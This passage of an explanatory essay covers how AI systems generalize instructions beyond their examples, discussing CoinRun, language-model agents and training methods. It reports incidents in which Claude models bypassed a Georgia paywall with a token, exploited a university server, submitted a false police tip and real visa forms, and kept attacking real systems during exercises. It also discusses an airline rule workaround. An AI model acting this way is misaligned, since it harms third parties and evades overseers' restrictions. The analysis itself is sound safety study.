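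The 2022 paper also tries to measure the difference. It compares how well two explanations account for a path through a grid: an agent heading for some square, or a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is directly in front of it. Paths that led reliably to the wrong square got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while aimless paths got 0.07. But the researchers generated these paths to test the measure, so the result is not evidence about the CoinRun agent. The result also depends on how simple a device has to be, because one that could react to the whole screen could imitate any agent.

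Shah and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining goal misgeneralization without reference to inner desires. Under their definition, a system misgeneralizes if its behaviour in the new setting amounts to performing some other task well and it could have performed the intended task. They count a system as able to do a task if a little extra training would make it do the task well. The CoinRun agent probably meets this condition. Armstrong and colleagues raised the share of coins collected to 71.7% with 100,000 further steps of training, compared with 200 million in the original run. They used a proprietary method in which a person picks between two candidate goals.

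In levels like those in the test, both descriptions predict that the agent will run past the coin, so it hardly matters which is right. Their predictions differ when the surroundings change more. A habit tends to break down, while an agent with a goal finds another way to the wrong place, which can be worse. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties, although it could see its own score. It did worse than it would have by acting at random, which would usually have earned it 0 or 1.

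## Language-model agents given rules and tasks in words

Koch and colleagues had no way to tell their game agent that the coin was what mattered, but they could have told a language-model agent. In such an agent, a language model reads a task in ordinary words and carries it out by running commands, clicking on web pages or sending messages. The class description is a sentence, which the model interprets based on what it learned from a vast amount of text.

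Suppose an employee asks an agent to delete the unused files on a shared drive. "Unused" could mean at least three things.

| File | Not opened for a year | No program refers to it | Nobody will need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abandoned draft from 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tax records that the firm must keep for seven years | Yes | Yes | No |
| A script that the accountant runs by hand every two years | Yes | Yes | No |
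| A log that a program adds to every night and nobody reads | No | No | Yes |

The employee presumably means the last column, but an ordinary clean-up program can only check the other two, so it would delete the tax records along with the draft. Unlike a mine or a logic tree, a language model has read a great deal about tax, so it would probably spare the tax records. It is less likely to spare the script, because nothing in the file shows the accountant's habits. Other common words cause the same trouble. A folder called "temporary" may hold the only copy of somebody's thesis, and customers may have started to rely on a "test" database.

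The disadvantage is that nobody has written down how the model interprets the instruction. Anyone can work out which files a 365-day rule will delete, but two models told to delete "unused" files may delete different ones, and so may the same model on different days. A company that switches to a newer model may change which cases the instruction covers without changing its wording. Moyes wanted to forbid such changes in weapons unless somebody had approved them.

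An agent with a web browser can take thousands of different actions, whereas a mine can only explode. The agent's instructions therefore have to describe a class of permitted or forbidden actions as well as a class of things to act on, and the actions can be just as hard to foresee as the things.

### Changing a ticket that cannot be changed

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published when the company released the model in November 2025, reports the model's results on τ2-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on realistic tasks involving several steps. In one scenario, the model works as a service agent for an airline, and a distressed customer wants to move his flights by two days. The airline doesn't allow changes to his basic economy ticket, so the correct response on the benchmark is to refuse.

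The model searched the policy for other options and found a rule that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". It planned to upgrade the customer to economy or business class first and then change his flights, which the policy allows in those cabins. The customer would have to pay more.

The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)" and said it failed because the benchmark's design did not account for it. Anthropic also said that in other contexts, finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking, or gaming a rule or objective. Anthropic was advertising the model, so it had a reason to judge the solution favorably, but it also published the model's reasoning and the line of policy.

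There is a good case that the model followed the rules. The line mentions basic economy by name, so whoever wrote it must have expected some of these customers to upgrade. After upgrading, the customer holds an economy booking, which can be changed. To refuse him, the airline would need a rule that an economy ticket stays unchangeable if it began as basic economy, and none of the lines Anthropic quotes mention one. He would also be paying for the flexibility he wanted.

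The case against the model's solution begins with the phrase "without changing the flights". The Decoder, a technology news site, takes it to mean that a customer can upgrade without also having to change his flights. But it could also mean that he may upgrade only if the flights stay the same, in which case the line excludes exactly what this customer requested. The model identified this problem, writing that he wanted to change the flights and "not just the cabin", and got around it by splitting his request into two.

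Splitting a transaction to stay within the wording of a rule is sometimes plainly evasion. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and dividing a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The airline case differs because the first step, besides avoiding the rule, gets the customer a better ticket and the airline more money.

Whether that money is enough depends on what the rule is for. Presumably the airline makes its cheap ticket inflexible so that people who want flexibility will pay for a more expensive one. Suppose basic economy costs $200 and economy costs $260. Suppose also that 100 customers would pay the extra $60 in case they need to change their flights, and that 10 of them eventually do.

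| | All 100 buy economy | All 100 buy basic economy, and ten upgrade later |
|---|---|---|
| Fares paid at booking | $26,000 | $20,000 |
| Upgrades at $60 each | None | $600 |
| Total | $26,000 | $20,600 |

If customers learn that they can upgrade whenever they need to, the airline loses $5,400. It would have to charge $600 for a late upgrade to break even. But this customer had already bought the cheap ticket, and upgrading him brings in $60 the airline might not otherwise have received. A human agent who occasionally does this for someone in distress does the airline no harm, but a model that answers every customer the same way has in effect changed the airline's policy.

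The rule's wording seems to favor the model. Whether the model's action fits the rule's purpose is less clear, because that depends on the price of the upgrade and on how many people hear about it. If the benchmark's designers had considered the upgrade and still wanted a refusal, the model made a false negative error by granting a request it should have turned down. If they had never thought of it, they had no aim on the question, as in Hart's example of the toy car in the park. The response still had to be marked, so the answer key settled the question even if the designers had never considered it.

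### An invented tip about a murder

The customer and ticket in the airline scenario were imaginary, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude models took on real websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

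Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions given to the model, whose task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". The instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything "destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder, which included a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

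The model may well have followed every instruction literally. It entered no personal data and bought nothing. Whether the tip was "destructive" depends on how broadly the word is read. It certainly covers deleting somebody's records, but less clearly a lie that could waste a week of a detective's time. Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently just producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it says further analysis may change this view. The police, however, would receive the tip as a real message.

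A list of forbidden actions covers only what its writers thought of, the same weakness Moyes saw in lists of things a weapon should spare. The writers here also had the model visit pages at random, so they could not know what it would find. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a form on which an invented answer could do serious harm. A trial of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of reaching such a page, so the instructions would probably look safe. In 100,000 runs, the model would reach about ten such pages.

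An instruction to fill in forms but never submit them would have prevented the tip to the police, even if nobody had foreseen it. It would also have stopped the model from completing many harmless tasks, such as searching a library catalogue, which often requires submitting a form. The testers could have allowed submissions only on sites they owned, but the tests would then have been less varied.

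But the instructions are only partly to blame. A temporary worker given the same list would not take it as permission to pretend to have witnessed a murder. Anyone who gives instructions relies on the reader to fill in such unstated limits, as the father in Hart's church relied on his son. Claude Haiku 4.5's training data certainly included the rule that people should not lie to the police, but the model did not apply it to this task.

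The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them. For the model, this was luck. Anthropic discovered the tip only on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A more convincing tip could have misled an investigation for most of that time.

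### Practice forms and public data

Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic asked another model to complete a mock government form. When the mock page failed to load, or the model had closed it, the model went to the US State Department's live site instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them.

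The model may have misunderstood the scope of its task, taking it to be completing that form wherever it could find a copy. But the word "practice" is clear here, because an application on the State Department's own site is plainly a real one. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune describes what appears to be the same case, in which a model submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This suggests that the model was supposed to stop. If it had been told to stop and had understood, clearer wording would not have helped.

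The model's two choices may have different explanations. It may have gone to the live site because it misread the task, and then submitted the forms despite knowing that it should not. The first mistake would have been almost harmless if the model had stopped before submitting the forms.

Something similar happened in Georgia with the word "public". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that it was using Claude internally "for a statistics project to pull public data". Georgia makes its total vote counts available to anyone, but charges a fee. An old version of a state agency's website gave visitors an access token, which works like a digital entry pass. Claude requested one and got the counts without paying. It did not access the voter registration system or any individual voter's records, so the known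 harm is an unpaid fee.

Data can be public because anyone is allowed to have it or because anyone can get it free. The vote counts were public only in the first sense, so the instruction probably covered them. It left open how Claude could get them, but a person sent to fetch public records would know to pay for them or to come back and ask. Anthropic says nobody asked Claude to request the token.

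As in the airline case, Claude found a route that the people in charge had left open. But the airline would have received the price of an upgrade, while Georgia received nothing. When a rule's wording doesn't settle whether a route is legitimate or an evasion, it seems useful to check whether the route still serves the rule's purpose. The airline's rule exists partly to make people pay for flexibility, and the upgrade does that at least to some extent, whereas the token entirely defeated the fee's purpose of making people pay for data.

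### Restrictions that the agent had understood

An agent misreads the scope of an instruction if it acts on something because it wrongly thinks the instruction covers it. It disregards a restriction if it understands that the restriction applies and acts anyway. Both can lead to the same action, but only the misreading is a failure of the class description. A better description or a question to the user may correct a misreading, but will do little about an agent that already knows what the user wants.

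Several of Anthropic's cases look more like disregard than misreading. Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool it needed on a university's website. According to Bot Mutiny, it found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. A request for scientific analysis is unlikely to contain wording that a model could misread as permission to break into a server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it.

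Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. The term covers both looking for another copy of a page that fails to load, which most users would want, and getting around a fee or login, which somebody set up to control who may come in. Cross points out that finding a way around a blocked path is also what makes agents useful, so a company can't simply train it out of them. The agent has to distinguish accidental obstacles from deliberate restrictions.

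One can test for the difference by correcting the agent's apparent misunderstanding and seeing whether it still does the same thing. Anthropic tried this after a more serious set of incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

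At first, this seems to be a case of misread scope that was hardly the model's fault. The model had permission to attack the machines in the exercise and had been told there were no others, so any real system it found would have seemed to be part of the exercise. Because the description was false, even a model that understood it perfectly could have attacked the wrong machine.

But Anthropic then edited one transcript to give the model stronger signs that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, so the false description can't be the whole explanation. The model might still have thought a simulation more likely. If it put the chance that the systems were real at 20%, it neither misread the instruction nor knowingly broke it, but it took a risk when it should have stopped. In some of the incidents, the models did try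 to stop.

Anthropic calls the actions misaligned. It thinks they are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and notes that everything the models did was an attempt to solve the exercises.

Such severe incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as bad as these four. Many of the transcripts came from tests and training, so the search does not give a rate for ordinary work. Nobody can calculate a rate for the milder cases in the October report either. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed. The cases show that these errors happen and, in some detail, how they happen,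 but not which kind is more common.

### When an agent should ask

A language-model agent, unlike a mine or a spam filter, can ask what an instruction means. It should ask if the chance that it has misread the instruction, multiplied by the damage a misreading would do, is greater than the disruption caused by interrupting someone.

Asking about each item would defeat the purpose of describing a class. If the shared drive holds 10,000 files and each question takes the employee a minute, she will spend 167 hours answering. But the agent can ask about kinds of file instead. "Do old tax records count as unused?" might settle 400 files at once, and a dozen such questions might settle nearly all the doubtful files. A question can also make the employee decide something she had never considered, which the agent could not have found in her words however well it read them.

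The agent can also reduce the damage from a wrong guess. If it moves the files to a folder that it will empty in 30 days, the accountant has a month to notice that her script is missing, so fewer questions are worth asking. But she runs the script only every two years, so she would probably not notice in time. The model could not do anything similar with the police tip, because it could not withdraw the form after submitting it.

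Users do not always want questions. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 4.5 reports as praise that the model "handles ambiguity and reasons about tradeoffs without hand-holding". It also describes a planning mode for its coding tool, in which Claude asks clarifying questions at the start and then writes a plan that the user can edit before any work begins. This is a sensible compromise for doubts that anyone can foresee, such as what counts as unused. It would not have helped much with the visa forms, because the doubt arose only once the practice page was gone.

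The agent must also notice that there is something to ask. The model in the airline scenario clearly noticed, since it wrote out the objection to its own plan, and it could have checked with the airline before upgrading anybody. In the Philadelphia case, if Anthropic's explanation is right, the model saw nothing wrong with the tip, so permission to ask questions would have made no difference. Training can make a model more likely to ask, but it has to cover cases where the wording seems clear but following it would lead to a bad result.

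An agent that asks a question also needs someone there to answer it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted its tip at 11:27 on a Saturday night, during an automated test. An agent that runs unattended needs an instruction for what to do when no reply comes. For forms on other people's websites, the safest instruction is to leave them unsent until a person has looked at them.

For now, Anthropic has taken the blunter step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Like the ICRC's limits on where a weapon may operate, this restricts what the agent can encounter without changing how it interprets its instructions. Anthropic says its new tools blocked all the cases in the October report in tests, but it already knew about those cases, and a model sent to random web pages will find others. The company's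 customers use the same models on the live internet, where they can't remove every situation they didn't foresee when writing their instructions.

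## Training a system to apply a class beyond its examples

Customers will use an agent around things that nobody listed for it, so it must be trained to recognize members of the class that nobody thought to include in its examples. Developers have tried choosing better examples, training several rival classifiers, extending concepts as the world changes, teaching the reason for a rule, and having the system refer doubtful cases to a person.

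### Examples that break accidental links

If every military truck in a detector's training pictures is green and every civilian truck is white, the detector can label them all correctly by colour. More pictures of the same kind won't change this. The developer needs pictures of some green civilian trucks and some white military ones to break the accidental link between colour and class. She also needs near misses, which are things outside the class that closely resemble its members. For tanks, a near miss could be a tracked excavator. Without near misses, the detector can label anything on tracks as a tank and still make no mistakes in training.

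The new examples don't have to cover every case. Koch and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level. Their agent could then handle coins anywhere in the level, even in the first four fifths, where it had never seen one in training. An agent that just ran to the end wall would probably have missed some of the coins in training, so going for the coin earned more reward.

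Text classifiers also learn accidental links. In one common task, a model classifies a pair of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small model was right 89.4% of the time. The same kind of model, trained on the second sentence alone, was still right 61.6% of the time, although guessing would give 33.3% and the question makes no sense without the first sentence. The wording of the second sentences must therefore contain clues to the answers.

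The proposed remedy is to have a language model write counterfactual examples. A trainer might pair "Nobody is outside" with one first sentence that it contradicts and another that it follows from, so that its wording alone no longer predicts the answer. The 61.6% figure shows that a shortcut exists, but it doesn't measure how much the model that reads both sentences relies on it. That model may answer many of the same questions by comparing the sentences.

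People have to notice an accidental link between a feature and the label before they can write examples to break it. Invariant learning tries to remove the need to notice it by comparing data from several sources and keeping only the features that relate to the label in the same way in all of them. If most phishing reaches one company at night and another by day, but requests for passwords are a sign of phishing at both, a phishing filter should keep the password feature and ignore the hour.

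*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that this can fail even with unlimited data if the accidental link is the same in every source. Data from fifty companies that all get their phishing at night may be less useful than data from two that get it at different times. The paper also constructs cases in which the data determine the answer but no fast algorithm can find it, assuming that a related problem is as hard as it appears. Those cases are artificial, so varied sources probably matter more in practice. Such variety is hard to get for decoys, because nobody can collect data on a disguise that the enemy hasn't built yet.

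### Several hypotheses and a question

When two features always occur together in the training examples and a developer can't separate them, the developer can train a system to learn both explanations of the labels, then ask a person which one is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, called DivDis, and illustrates it with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background, and both would label every training picture correctly. A person can settle which is wanted by labelling a single picture of a cow in a desert.

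DivDis uses one neural network with several "heads", which share most of the network but give separate answers. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

errors of each head + λ₁ × mutual information between the heads + λ₂ × departure from the expected mix of labels

The errors are measured on the labelled pictures, and the other two terms on unlabelled pictures from the new setting. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much those two terms count. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The table shows the mutual information for two heads that each classify 50 of 100 new pictures as cows.

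| How the heads relate | Both say cow | Both say camel | They differ | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always disagree | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 bit |
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0 bits |

Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent, because a head that always contradicted the other would be using exactly the same features. The last term in the sum prevents a head from calling every new picture a cow, which would also count as independent. After training, a person labels the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the head that classified the most of them correctly.

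Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. In training, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land, while the test included every combination. DivDis was right 82.4% of the time on its worst combination. Two networks trained separately in the usual way scored 34.8%, presumably because both had learned to classify by the background. Letting a person choose the better of those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%. In another comparison, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting beat two rival methods that used 128.

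The method also worked on a more realistic problem, detecting tumours in images from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data. It scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method. It did poorly on celebrity photographs, getting only 55.0% right in its worst group. Another method, JTT, got 81.1% right in its worst group when the researchers tuned it with labels for every group, but only 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

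DivDis can only find a difference that shows up in the unlabelled data. If the unlabelled pictures include no cows in deserts and no camels on grass, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background will give them all the same labels. Even a few such pictures may not be enough. If the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows and camels, and 95% of the animals are on their usual ground, a perfect animal classifier and a perfect background classifier will agree on 95% of them. Their mutual information is then about 0.7 bits, so training penalizes the pair of heads the developer wants. She could reduce λ₁, but then both heads might learn the background. The person who answers the question also has to know the answer, and Friedl's engineer would not know it for code with subtle flaws.

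Other researchers have used the same idea. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), published at about the same time, also trains a group of classifiers to differ on unlabelled data from outside the training set. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) also uses the group to detect unfamiliar inputs, and it needs no separate unlabelled set. This helps developers who can't collect data from the new setting in advance, but it gives the method less information about which differences will matter there. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) applies several hypotheses to test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the inputs it receives in use.

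### Extending a concept when its features come apart

A cow in a desert is still clearly a cow, but Stuart Armstrong, who led the rerun of CoinRun and co-founded Aligned AI, is also interested in cases where the concept itself stops making sense. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, he uses "model splintering" to describe features or concepts that are valid in one model of the world breaking down in another. "Concept extrapolation" means extending a concept from the first model to the second.

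AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, gives examples of extending a concept to new cases, some harder than others. A car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. The concept of energy carried over from Newton's physics to relativity with some changes. The old idea of temperature split into two, a quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. The meaning of "mother" also split once medicine could divide the role among three women.

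A commenter on the post asked how model splintering differs from underspecification, the machine-learning term for data that many models fit equally well. In simple cases like the cow and the grass, the two seem to differ little. Armstrong gives a similar example, a set of pictures in which smiling people have "happy" written across them and other people have "sad". A system rewarded for producing the "happy" pictures could later learn to change the writing, and its designers would then have to say whether they had wanted the smile or the word.

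Armstrong adds that a system can get its rival hypotheses from unlabelled data, by learning which features occur separately there and ignoring the rest. For example, a classifier might be trained on images of two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", and of two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the classifier could use any single curve of either digit, so there are hundreds of hypotheses. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the choice between top and bottom becomes important. If they include digits made of mismatched halves, other hypotheses matter.

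A system with several candidate goals could pursue a cautious combination of them. Armstrong suggests adding their logarithms, which gives each goal diminishing returns. Suppose a system has a budget of 100 and can't tell whether its goal is to make people happy, at 10 each, or to make videos of happy people, at 1 each. If it maximizes the total number of happy people and videos, it will spend everything on videos. If it maximizes the sum of the logarithms instead, it will spend 50 on each goal, producing 5 happy people and 50 videos. This wastes half the budget but avoids the outcome in which nobody is happy. For a decision such as whether to fire, the closest equivalent is to act only if doing so fits every candidate goal, which reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

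Aligned AI tested its method, ACE, on CoinRun. Armstrong and colleagues let a trained agent continue learning on levels where the coin had moved, without giving it any reward there. ACE derived two candidate rewards, and the agent received one extra bit of information identifying the correct one. ACE raised the agent's share of the coins to 71.7%. The agent also turned back for the coin where the standard agent had stayed stuck at the wall. A "prudent" version never received the extra bit and pursued the average of the two rewards.

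Fortune (2023) reports that ACE needed 50 examples with the coin in different places, and that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many. Koch's agents had 2,000 such levels when the coin moved in 2% of the 100,000 training levels, though Koch and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest number that would work. The evidence for ACE comes from Armstrong and colleagues at Aligned AI, which was selling the method and had recently raised $730,000 from investors. The method was proprietary, with a patent pending, so outsiders could not easily repeat the experiment.

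The first objection to the broader idea from AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, was that some feature of the world is always new. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day, and in principle any goal could change when the blockchain reaches a new length. Armstrong agreed that splintering happens constantly and that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and growing, but he said the number of useful and acceptable ones is not.

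Filan then asked about goals that conflict completely. Someone who now wants a high bank balance might always want it high, or might want it low once the blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point the two goals are opposed, so no cautious combination can satisfy both. Armstrong accepted that the method does not really work for strictly opposed values, and called it "more a placeholder than a full method". He would ignore a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour pointed to it. When Filan asked how a program would know to do this, Armstrong suggested favouring simpler goals and considering what people think about their own values, since few of them would want their values to reverse for no reason. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, the puzzle of why we may expect the future to resemble the past.

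That comparison is fair, because anything that learns has to assume that most changes don't matter. But a method that needs people to say which changes matter can't settle the hardest cases for them. Everybody agrees that the length of the blockchain is irrelevant to a bank balance, but it is much less obvious whether a shop's fraud filter should treat an honest customer's software agent as just another way of paying.

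Armstrong thinks asking a person to choose is only a "practical stopgap for current systems". He sees getting the right candidate onto the list as a bigger problem than choosing from it. The bird pictures support this, since a person's choice helped very little when both networks had learned the background.

Sometimes designers don't know what they want. Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive meant to maximize a company's share price. It makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and the government bans them. The shares become worthless, but the shareholders own the only teddies in existence and gain status and companionship from them. Armstrong says he could decide either way. He thinks people usually reach "non-stupid" judgements about such cases, but that these may depend on which analogy they think of first. If so, two systems could both extrapolate human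 values well and still disagree, and somebody would have to decide, as with Hart's toy car.

### Teaching the reason for a rule

An employee who tells an agent to delete unused files may want more space on the drive, or she may want the firm to stop keeping old customer data. A tiny old list of customer names isn't worth the risk of deleting if she wants space, but it should go if she is worried about customer data. Knowing her reason lets the agent decide cases that the word "unused" doesn't settle, and Fuller made the same argument about laws.

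Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether giving a model reasons helps in training. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant in a very similar position did not misbehave. The rate fell only to 15%, although the similarity should have made the lesson easy to carry over.

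They then produced new examples by telling the assistant to think carefully about honesty, rules and human judgement, and removed that instruction before training. In these examples the assistant still behaved well but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and training on them worked far better. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

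| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with better reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most relevant to extending a class beyond its examples, because the training examples only show the model advising a user who faces the dilemma, yet they changed what the model did when it had to act itself. This training also produced the best overall score on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on similar dilemmas can lower the rate on the dilemmas without improving behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky, because it makes the problem harder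 to detect without removing much of it.

The reasons themselves may not have made the difference. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. That step presumably improved the reasoning, but it may have improved other things too. Changes unrelated to reasons also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training conversations, and the model improved faster on the dilemmas even though it never needed the tools. Variety may therefore explain some of the success. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't fully explain several of their findings.

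Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who heads another line of work at Anthropic, was less optimistic about alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious method generalized poorly and wrote mainly about the methods that did better. They warn that a score of 0% on their dilemmas doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

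The incidents on real websites fit both accounts. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test. A model that had learned to behave well only in dilemmas like those might well invent a witness statement when filling in a form, though one case is weak evidence. Anthropic used the newer methods on every model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Claude Mythos 5 presumably had them, but it still kept attacking systems it had some reason to think were real.

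A model may also learn to give good reasons without acting on them. The explanations in the advice examples were addressed to users, and the researchers had turned off the model's extended private reasoning. But they found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests the training did more than teach them to recite it. In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, developers will learn less from the reasons a model writes down. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

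In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But this approach requires a way to measure the failure. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so somebody had already described the class of behaviour to remove.

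Reasons can help ordinary classifiers as well. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) trained models on labels together with the reasons for them. These models agreed with one another more than models trained on labels alone. When the researchers planted misleading features in the training set, the models trained with reasons also did best on clean test data. However, the trainer has to know the right reason and be able to express it. For example, a card payment is usually fraudulent because the owner did not authorize it, which the data don't record.

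### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A system that abstains in uncertain cases needs a measure of uncertainty, such as the classifier's confidence, the distance between the new case and the training examples, or the disagreement among several heads.

The main drawback of referring decisions to people is the time it takes. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and refers 2% of them, people have 200 to review. At five minutes each, that takes nearly 17 hours, which is full-time work for two people. Reifschneider's checks on boats flagged 4.9% of harmless traffic, so 10,000 harmless boats a day would mean 490 reviews, in addition to reviews of any hostile boats.

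Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on how well the system's doubt predicts its errors. Suppose the system would make 100 mistakes a day without them. If the 200 doubtful cases include 60 of those mistakes, the reviewers can correct more than half the total, and they find a mistake in three of every ten cases. If doubt is unrelated to error, 200 reviews will turn up about two mistakes. The reviewers would then have little reason to stay alert and might begin approving everything.

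More cases also need review when the world changes. If unfamiliar cases push the referral rate from 2% to 20%, the two reviewers have 2,000 cases a day just when the system is least reliable. An opponent could cause this increase by sending many odd-looking but harmless things. The designers therefore have to decide what happens to a case that nobody reviews in time. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, but a missile crew with one minute to act may be hit if it waits.

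A decoy may never reach the reviewers. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains one reason with a simple two-feature problem. The true class depends only on the first feature, but in training the second nearly always matches it, so the model learns to use both. This mistake affects the model's uncertainty estimates as well as its answers. People end up reviewing uncertain cases that the model would have got right anyway, while the model assigns high confidence to some cases that it gets wrong.

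In a numerical version, the model adds the two features to get a score s, then calculates the probability that a thing belongs to the class as 1 / (1 + e^−s). A thing actually belongs if its first feature is above zero.

| | First feature | Second feature | Model's probability | Really a member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member | 2 | 2 | 98% | Yes |
| Borderline member | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55% | Yes |
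| Decoy | −1 | 5 | 98% | No |

A system that refers cases to a person when it puts the probability of membership between 10% and 90% will refer the borderline member but act on the decoy. Measuring distance from the training examples would help, because few of them had the decoy's combination of a low first feature and a high second one. It would also flag the striped Russian trucks, which differ greatly from the green ones the detector was trained on, and a person could immediately recognize them as trucks.

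A classifier that refers unfamiliar echoes to a reviewer would not catch a Gerbera whose lens gives it the radar echo of a Shahed, because that echo is like those in the training examples. Even if the classifier referred every such drone, a reviewer looking at the same radar screen would be no better able to tell a Gerbera from a Shahed.

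## Testing whether a class generalizes as intended

A system that is confident about a decoy will not refer it to anyone, so its developers have to find such mistakes by testing. They usually set aside perhaps a tenth of their data at random, train the system on the rest, and then test it on the part they set aside. This test shows whether the system has just memorized its examples. But the held-out data contains the same kinds of things as the training data, in the same proportions and with the same accidental links. In CoinRun, a random tenth of the training levels would all have had the coin at the right-hand end, so the agent that ran past moved coins would have done very well on them.

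### Models that tie on one test and differ on another

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the data, the type of model and the training procedure together) underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They showed that these models can behave very differently elsewhere, so the held-out score is not enough to choose between them.

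Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everybody can still catch the disease, infections grow each day at a rate of

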